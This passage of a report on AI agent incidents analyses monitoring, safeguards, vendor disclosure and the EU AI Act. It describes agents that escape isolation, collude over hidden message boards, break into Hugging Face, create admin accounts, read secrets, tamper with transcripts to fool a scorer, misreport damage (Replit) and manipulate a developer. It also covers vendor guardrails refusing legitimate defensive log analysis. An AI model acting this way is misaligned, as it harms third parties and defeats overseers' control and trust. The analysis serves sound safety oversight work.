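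The two hours of exposure at Meta include both the time staff took to notice the problem and the time they took to close the access again. Srikumar and Nguyen treat the whole period as detection delay, citing the case as one in which an agent exposed data for two hours before somebody caught it. Staff may have noticed after ten minutes and spent the rest of the time on the repair, or noticed late and repaired it quickly. If they were slow to notice, the remedy would be better alerts, but if the repair took most of the time, it would be a faster way to undo changes.

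The older Replit incident closely resembles the deletion at the mail-order company. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported publicly that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

Lemkin noticed the deletion only after it had happened, but in time to reverse it. If he had believed the agent's account of the damage, he might have lost the data for good, even though a backup existed. The freeze was an instruction, and nothing else protected the live database from the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. This external limit would have stopped the deletion even if the agent had ignored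 the freeze.

### An hour of attempts before one irreversible post

The OpenAI case is the clearest example of harm that no reaction could undo. OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for long periods. It gave the model a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the messaging service, but the model followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The isolated environment should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up looking for a way out, but this one kept looking and found one after an hour.

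OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one by a Claude model that another company was testing. The harm was mild because OpenAI mainly lost control over when to publish a research result. If the submission had contained customer data, the same delay would have allowed a serious breach.

A monitor that reacts to the post itself has almost no time to act. But the model had been trying to get around a restriction for an hour before the post, and a monitor that read the session as it developed could have paused it at any point in that time. OpenAI says the deployment was monitored, but does not say whether any person or system noticed the attempts as they happened.

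In another session, the model tried to recover other participants' private solutions. A scanner correctly blocked the first attempt after detecting an access credential, but this only delayed the model, which then worked around the scanner. The model was open about this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A person who read the comments could have intervened, but the scanner checked only the content passed to it.

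Sometimes luck prevents the harm. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases against its newer safeguards, the actions they missed included a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command had timed out before it took effect. OpenAI judged this low severity, which may be right for that machine. In a survey such as EMA's, it would probably count as a near miss, although no safeguard stopped it.

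### Three actions that a classifier stopped

Anthropic has described three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped in Anthropic staff's sessions. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, during a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or checked with the user.

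Only a control that acts before the command runs could have prevented the first incident, as with the email of the mail-order company's customer list. In the second, a person who reacted quickly might have saved some of the jobs, but the others would have lost any unsaved work. In the third, granting the role does no damage until somebody uses it, so a review of access rights the next morning might have been soon enough.

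All three look like overeager actions, the kind that Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch. The third is the most encouraging, because the command was dangerous only in relation to what the user had requested, and most of the classifier's misses in Anthropic's tests came from misreading what a user had authorised. External limits could also have stopped some of these actions. For example, the third command would have failed on an account that could not grant administrator rights, whatever the classifier decided.

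Anthropic does not date the three actions or say how many dangerous actions the classifier let through over the same period. It published them in the post announcing auto mode as the default, so it had a reason to choose good examples. These examples are evidence that the classifier can prevent serious harm in real work, which the experiments with planted commands could not show by themselves, but they do not help estimate its miss rate.

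### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn how the test scored their answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

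OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board's existence or significance |
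| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after an outage | Staff took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of a break-in | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
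| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity in its own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came one day after agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, and two weeks before the first serious break-in at Hugging Face. That was early enough to meet the timing condition. The responders worked out that the agents were using the system to exchange messages and move through the network. But they decided the test could continue, and eight days passed before anyone took the system offline. A faster or more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision.

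The decision is easier to understand given that the agents' task was to attack software, so staff expected to see signs of an attack. A company that uses an agent for server maintenance would have the same difficulty, because the agent's job is to restart services and change permissions, and an alert about such changes will usually be a false alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in early July the company had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

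On 5 July, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, then restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had found other routes to the internet and set up a new message board. Fixing one fault is usually enough after an honest mistake, such as the deletion of the son's record, but it is much less reliable with agents that keep looking for other ways to get the same result, particularly when hundreds of them share what they find.

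### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts during the days of the break-in, and Hugging Face, the victim, had to stop it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents acted against Hugging Face for about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Their last action came after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face stopped the break-in about two days after the agents first extracted confidential data, on Saturday 11 July.

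Part of those two days was avoidable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise. The security company Anzenna points out that this system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority, so it never woke the person on call. Like OpenAI in June, Hugging Face had detected something important but had not treated it as urgent. It has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

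Vendor guardrails then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done, and it first tried to do this with commercial models. Their guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours instead of days. Such false alarms are most harmful during an incident, so an operator whose response plan depends on a vendor's model should test beforehand whether the model will accept attack logs.

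OpenAI learned of its role mostly through Hugging Face, which published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, when credentials they had found matched ones that Hugging Face knew to be stolen. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises a Reuters report, gives a slightly different order. In that account, OpenAI began to suspect its own agent after reading Hugging Face's post, and found evidence in its logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Hugging Face's disclosure came first in both versions. Only 3.5% of the organisations in EMA's survey said they usually hear of out-of-scope actions from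 a customer or partner, but that may be the normal way to find out about harm in somebody else's systems.

Stopping the agents took longer still. Within hours of the alert, OpenAI's staff had closed the routes they knew of and removed 22 administrator accounts that the model had created. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They then found another copy, which they shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Shutdown can be much faster for an operator with one agent and one set of credentials, but an operator with agents in twenty departments might have trouble even listing them.

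### Whether production guardrails would have stopped the attack

OpenAI had left its production guardrails off to measure what the models could do without them. The incident was therefore a failure of isolation and observation, which were in place, rather than of the guardrails that customers receive.

OpenAI has since tested what the missing guardrails would have done. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded session OpenAI tried. Running the model with the standard instructions and program of OpenAI's Codex product could reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier level.

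Both results are plausible, and the second matters most for ordinary users because it suggests that the same model behaves very differently in a normal product. But both come from the vendor, OpenAI, after the incident, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated them. Blocking "most" attempts is also less reassuring with so many agents, because each attempt is another chance for the guardrail to fail. These agents also posted their successes for the others to use, so one miss could undo many correct blocks.

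OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The team actually had more warning than that, because the 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. The more important change may be OpenAI's requirement to pause after a severe alert unless staff can rule out a real problem, since in June the tests continued by default.

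Observation also depends on records that the agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported some of the agent's actions because the agents had tampered with them. All the tampering they saw was small in scale and aimed to mislead the automatic scorer, with no sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, but it would also have misled a reviewer who trusted the transcripts. The agents did not try to falsify their reasoning, so anyone who read it would still have found them discussing the plan. At OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An operator should keep the log and the monitor's credentials where the agent cannot access them.

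### What the tests imply for ordinary use

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes four similar incidents disclosed soon afterwards. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. One of the break-ins had gone undetected for months. On 5 August, Meta said that a model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. A few days later, researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

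Detection took two days at Hugging Face and months in one of Anthropic's cases, but the difference probably has little to do with diligence. Hundreds of agents taking thousands of actions over a weekend are hard to overlook, whereas a single agent that gets in, finds what it needs and leaves may do nothing that a monitor would flag. How quickly a company detects a conspicuous incident is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would detect a less visible one.

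Most operators never ask an agent to break into anything, and they run it with the vendor's guardrails on. The tests also contain traps that are rare in ordinary jobs. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent that processes invoices has little reason to look for hidden weaknesses in software, and these cases are very weak evidence of how often it would.

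They are still relevant, though, because the earliest attempt that OpenAI describes did not come from a security test. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to online files that it could not reach. After a long time, it tried to get around the restriction on internet access and failed. Employees give agents similar tasks every day, usually without realising that a link is broken or a password is missing. In ordinary use the agent will probably stop and ask, as earlier models did when they couldn't reach GitHub. The more persistent model did not, and vendors are training models to be persistent because customers want long jobs finished.

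The case also qualifies the argument for external limits. OpenAI's agents worked in an isolated environment that depended on a software installation service with internet access. The agents found weaknesses in the service that neither OpenAI nor its supplier knew about. An operator who tries a few forbidden operations before each run would not discover such a weakness. The danger is remote for most operators, since their agents aren't searching for flaws, but it is still a reason to connect an isolated agent to as few services as possible and to monitor the environment's boundary.

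The mistakes people made are the part most directly relevant to other companies. An on-call employee saw a real warning and thought it was normal. A team noticed something strange in May, but the people in charge in July did not know about it. An alert arrived on a weekend and did not wake anyone. None of these mistakes required a powerful model, and companies with smaller security teams than OpenAI's or Hugging Face's will probably make them more often.

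The AI Security Institute's case shows a risk in relying on human approval. The developer the model tried to persuade was a safeguard, because malicious code could not get in without somebody's approval. If an agent can contact the person who approves its work, or pose as somebody that person trusts, the approval is only as reliable as that person's ability to resist persuasion. The experiments on approval prompts did not test this risk.

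### Why the cases cannot give a rate

A safeguard stopped the action in three of the eight cases, and the harm came first in the other five. This is not a reliable measure of how often safeguards fail, because some incidents are never reported. A company has little reason to announce that an agent tried something harmful and failed, unless it is promoting the safeguard, and incidents that nobody noticed can't be reported.

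A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Both columns assume 1,000 dangerous actions, and all of the numbers are invented:

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in time | 900 | 90 |
| Noticed after harm | 60 | 600 |
| Never noticed | 40 | 310 |
| Stopped actions that become public | 1 in 300, so 3 | 1 in 30, so 3 |
| Harmful actions that become public | 1 in 12, so 5 | 1 in 120, so 5 |

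The public could see the same three successes and five failures whether the safeguards stop 90% of dangerous actions or 9%. To tell which, somebody would need to know how many stopped actions the companies did not report and how many harmful actions nobody found.

Published detection delays probably understate the true average, because incidents that have not yet been discovered are left out. An incident that began in May and takes a year to discover cannot appear in an account written in August. The months-long case at Anthropic would have been missing from a list compiled in June. Deletions are also more likely to be discovered than leaks, because the owner of a deleted database soon notices it is gone, while a copied database still works.

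The number of reports is equally hard to interpret. The four disclosures that TechTarget lists came within about three weeks of OpenAI's announcement. More capable models may explain part of the cluster, but a prominent case also leads companies to search their old logs and journalists to ask questions. A rise in reports after such a case may mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or it may reflect a welcome increase in scrutiny.

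Incident databases inherit these problems and can add their own. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which is compiled from press articles. Its summary, written by a model, attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent that acted without approval and omits the employee who followed the agent's advice. Someone counting entries by cause would file the case under autonomous action, although the more useful lesson is that a person trusted the agent's answer.

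Even a detailed investigation depends on what the company is willing to share. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company, and received more than a thousand full transcripts. But their inquiry mainly covered 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the warnings of May and June or OpenAI's own response. The best evidence on why staff let the test continue on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, though they say they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

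METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent inquiries with a wider scope. According to The Decoder, it wants them to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to provide the basic facts sooner. For an operator, the most useful of these facts would be when the harmful action began, when somebody or something first noticed it, and when it stopped. Of the five harmful cases in the table, only the attack on Hugging Face has all three of these times.

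## What vendors disclose and what rules require of operators

An operator who relies on a vendor's guardrails needs to know what the guardrails do and how often they fail, but few vendors publish enough to tell. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, such as Claude Code; five worked through a web browser; and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers recorded what each vendor had made public by 31 December 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

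For each of 30 agents, the Index has 45 entries, eight of which concern safety, testing and effects on society. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 safety entries.

| What the vendor had made public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed trace of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results of capability tests | 9 |
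| Results of the vendor's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Safety tests by an outside party | 3 |

A buyer could therefore find out how capable an agent was more often than how it failed. An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because the vendor may have kept its test results private. Safeguards may also work poorly even when a vendor discloses a lot about them. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, but the auto mode that Anthropic added a few months later has missed between 5.7% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. Anthropic's customers can look up some of those figures and consider which test resembles their own work.

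The gaps were largest for business platforms, the products that companies are most likely to build on. Two-thirds of their safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Business platforms mostly document compliance and data security, for example with a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Such a report may show that the vendor's servers are secure, but it doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes such as deleting the wrong record.

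Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a buyer might turn to the model developer's safety results instead. Staufer and colleagues warn that this can give false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and permissions that the platform adds. The model developer often can't see those additions. Anthropic wrote in its autonomy study that it can see little of how customers' agents are built and has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. If a customer's agent split a payment into five transfers, Anthropic might see five unrelated requests.

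### Whether the product lets anyone step in

Approval prompts varied with the type of agent. The Index lists three agents that ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result, even if they saw the agent make a mistake.

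Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the mail-order company had to shut down its customer-service agent to halt a faulty clean-up of its records, staff might well hesitate, and stopping the clean-up would take longer.

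Breeze closely matches the mail-order company's agent because it works mainly on a company's internal databases. When a customer sets up an agent, HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but an agent triggered by data changes can run in the background without approval. HubSpot named an outside firm that had tested the product's security, but it did not publish the method or results. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform, which can't foresee every use, and the customer, who can't inspect the model.

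These entries describe the products as of the end of 2025, and some have probably changed since. The Index also leaves out agents that only write code, and its researchers did not test any of the products.

### What vendors leave to the customer

In the post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic says that the feature relies on classification systems and "therefore does not eliminate risk", which is why it still recommends personal review of high-stakes production changes. That leaves the operator to decide which changes are high-stakes and to make sure that somebody reviews them. A company can set the default mode centrally or turn auto mode off for everyone. If it does neither, each developer has to remember to switch modes before working on a live system.

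OpenAI's guide asks for much more. When the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor secures the service, keeps customers' data separate and protects any credentials it stores. The customer still has to limit the access it grants and check that the limits work. OpenAI ends the guide with a checklist for security chiefs:

- keep an inventory of agents, with an owner, a purpose and a list of reachable systems for each
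- rank agents by the harm they could do
- before giving an agent more reach, write down how it could fail or be abused
- limit each agent's access to what the task needs, and require an independent check before it sends money, changes records or contacts customers
- test the safeguards with planted instructions and inappropriate tool calls
- review an agent again when its tools, data or autonomy change
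- make sure staff can see what an agent did and stop it

Companies can easily neglect to review an agent's connections to other programs after they change. An update may let a read-only connection write data, so OpenAI advises customers to block new functions until somebody has reviewed them. Two harmless functions can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read the customer table and send email can leak the table, even if the company had good reasons to approve each function separately.

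OpenAI also wants operators to rehearse their response before they give agents broad autonomy, including a drill for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. An operator that followed the whole guide would be relying on more than observation and vendor guardrails. Many operators probably do much less, since almost half of the organisations in EMA's survey could not easily produce a month's record of one agent's actions.

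The guide is only advice, so the contract and the applicable law determine who pays when an agent causes a loss. It is fair to hold the operator responsible for the permissions it grants, because it controls them. It is less fair to hold it responsible for a model or classifier that the vendor can change and the operator can't inspect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis, points out that software providers in the United States have sometimes passed risk management on to end users, and that this can fail when the people responsible lack practical control.

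### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its demanding duties, including human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or helps to keep one safe, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, essential services and the administration of justice.

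The risk categories depend more on a system's purpose than on the damage its actions could do. A bank's agent that assesses whether people qualify for a loan would normally be high-risk, while the mail-order company's agent probably would not be, although it could delete every customer record.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because users can give them almost any task. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms would not be enough if the vendor's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

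The operator should therefore read those terms carefully. Suppose a vendor clearly excludes hiring decisions, and the mail-order company uses the agent to screen job applicants anyway. By changing the system's intended purpose, the company may take on the provider's legal duties. The vendor would normally have to help it comply, for example by describing the system's known failures, but not if the vendor has clearly excluded that use.

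### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to stop the system so that it "come[s] to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 therefore requires that the people watching the system also have the power to intervene.

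Article 26 applies to the deployer, the Act's term for what this report calls the operator. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend use if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights arises.

Gardhouse and colleagues read this monitoring duty as "only passive observation and suspension". On their reading, the vendor must provide and explain an approval step, but the operator doesn't have to use it. Of all these rules, Article 26 comes closest to treating observation as sufficient. A bank could then comply by watching its loan agent and suspending it after the first unlawful refusals, which would protect later applicants but not those already refused.

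A regulator might take a stricter view, because deployers must also follow the instructions for use. If these require a person to confirm every refusal, a bank that ignored them would have a weak defence. Gardhouse and colleagues argue, however, that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. How much a bank has to do may therefore depend on how precisely the vendor writes its instructions.

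The EU has postponed all of these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A major reason was that the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. Even with the standards, vendors will mostly assess their own systems, and outside assessment will be compulsory only in limited cases. The standards also set no threshold for when an agent is accurate enough to sell. Operators should therefore not expect official approval to replace their own checks.

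A separate, voluntary Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and 24 providers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Code lists loss of control among the risks that providers must assess, but according to Gardhouse and colleagues it does not discuss specific measures such as emergency stops. An operator therefore learns little from a vendor's signature about whether it could halt a particular agent.

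### Guidance written for agents

Two official texts address agents directly, and both treat monitoring as one layer of protection among several. The first is joint guidance from cyber-security agencies, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced on 1 May 2026. It calls for continuous monitoring but tells organisations not to rely on any single security mechanism.

The guidance urges this caution because an agent can work faster than people can monitor it, its logs can be long and repetitive, and its tools may act outside the area that the operator monitors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that people approve important decisions in advance, monitor agents live with the power to interrupt them, and audit their actions afterwards with a way to reverse them. Agents should have no write access to the logs. In the agencies' example,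 this restriction would have prevented the insider from getting the firewall logs deleted.

The agencies also recommend starting an agent with little access and expanding it as evidence builds. According to autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, a critical commentary that quotes the guidance, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Another recommendation is to have a second agent check new tasks against company policy. Yang's results suggest that this check would help less than it appears to if both agents misjudge the same tasks.

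Singapore's framework came earlier, in January 2026, when a minister launched it at the World Economic Forum (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, it offers guidance to organisations that build or buy agents. According to the technology news site FutureCIO, the framework first covers choosing suitable uses and limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and data, and then covers human accountability, with approval at "significant checkpoints".

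Computer Weekly quotes the framework's warning that people may over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. Dissanayake and colleagues appeared to find this complacency in their coding experiment. The framework's recommended remedies include approval checkpoints, training for human overseers, and testing and continuous monitoring throughout an agent's life. The legal publisher Mondaq adds regular audits to the list. An audit could expose complacency if the auditors counted the errors that reviewers had missed, but not if they only confirmed that somebody had clicked "approve".

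Mondaq also reports that, under the framework, organisations should use contracts to divide responsibility with outside suppliers for security, performance and data protection. The mail-order company would need to ask the vendor before deployment how quickly it must report a failed guardrail, which records it will hand over, and who pays to restore lost data. A small customer may have little power to negotiate these terms, but a refusal to answer would still be informative.

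### Mandatory approval and stop switches

Anthropic objects to rules that prescribe how people must supervise an agent. In a passage quoted by jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, it argues that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks regulators should instead ask whether people can intervene effectively.

The experiment with planted commands supports the first part of this argument, since most testers let the dangerous command through. OpenAI's guide also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools with less supervision. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the official texts described here don't require the rule Anthropic warns against. Article 14 calls for the ability to intervene, and the guidance from Singapore and the cyber-security agencies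 reserves approval for important steps.

Anthropic's alternative could be a demanding standard if regulators enforced it. An agent would probably fail if it had no documented stop option or if the user couldn't interrupt it before it finished. To pass, an operator might have to run a drill showing how long its staff take to notice a harmful action and halt the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that intervention will always work, even with the right equipment. Somebody has to specify the trigger for an automatic stop switch in advance, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. They call Article 14's assumptions about real-time understanding and reversal naive.

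Their first point applies less to a person with a stop button, who can react to something nobody predicted if she notices it. Their second point is harder to answer. Suppose the mail-order company's agent has to merge two customer records and then update the billing system. If somebody stops it between the two steps, the records won't match the bills, so stopping the agent creates a new error. The company can fix that error, but it can't restore a safe state after a leak.

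The same difficulty limits Anthropic's proposal, because nobody can intervene after an instant, irreversible action. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might slow agents little on average, since it would interrupt those in Anthropic's sample about eight times per 1,000 actions. But an agent that answers customers' emails would stop at every reply, and the employee approving the replies might soon stop reading them.
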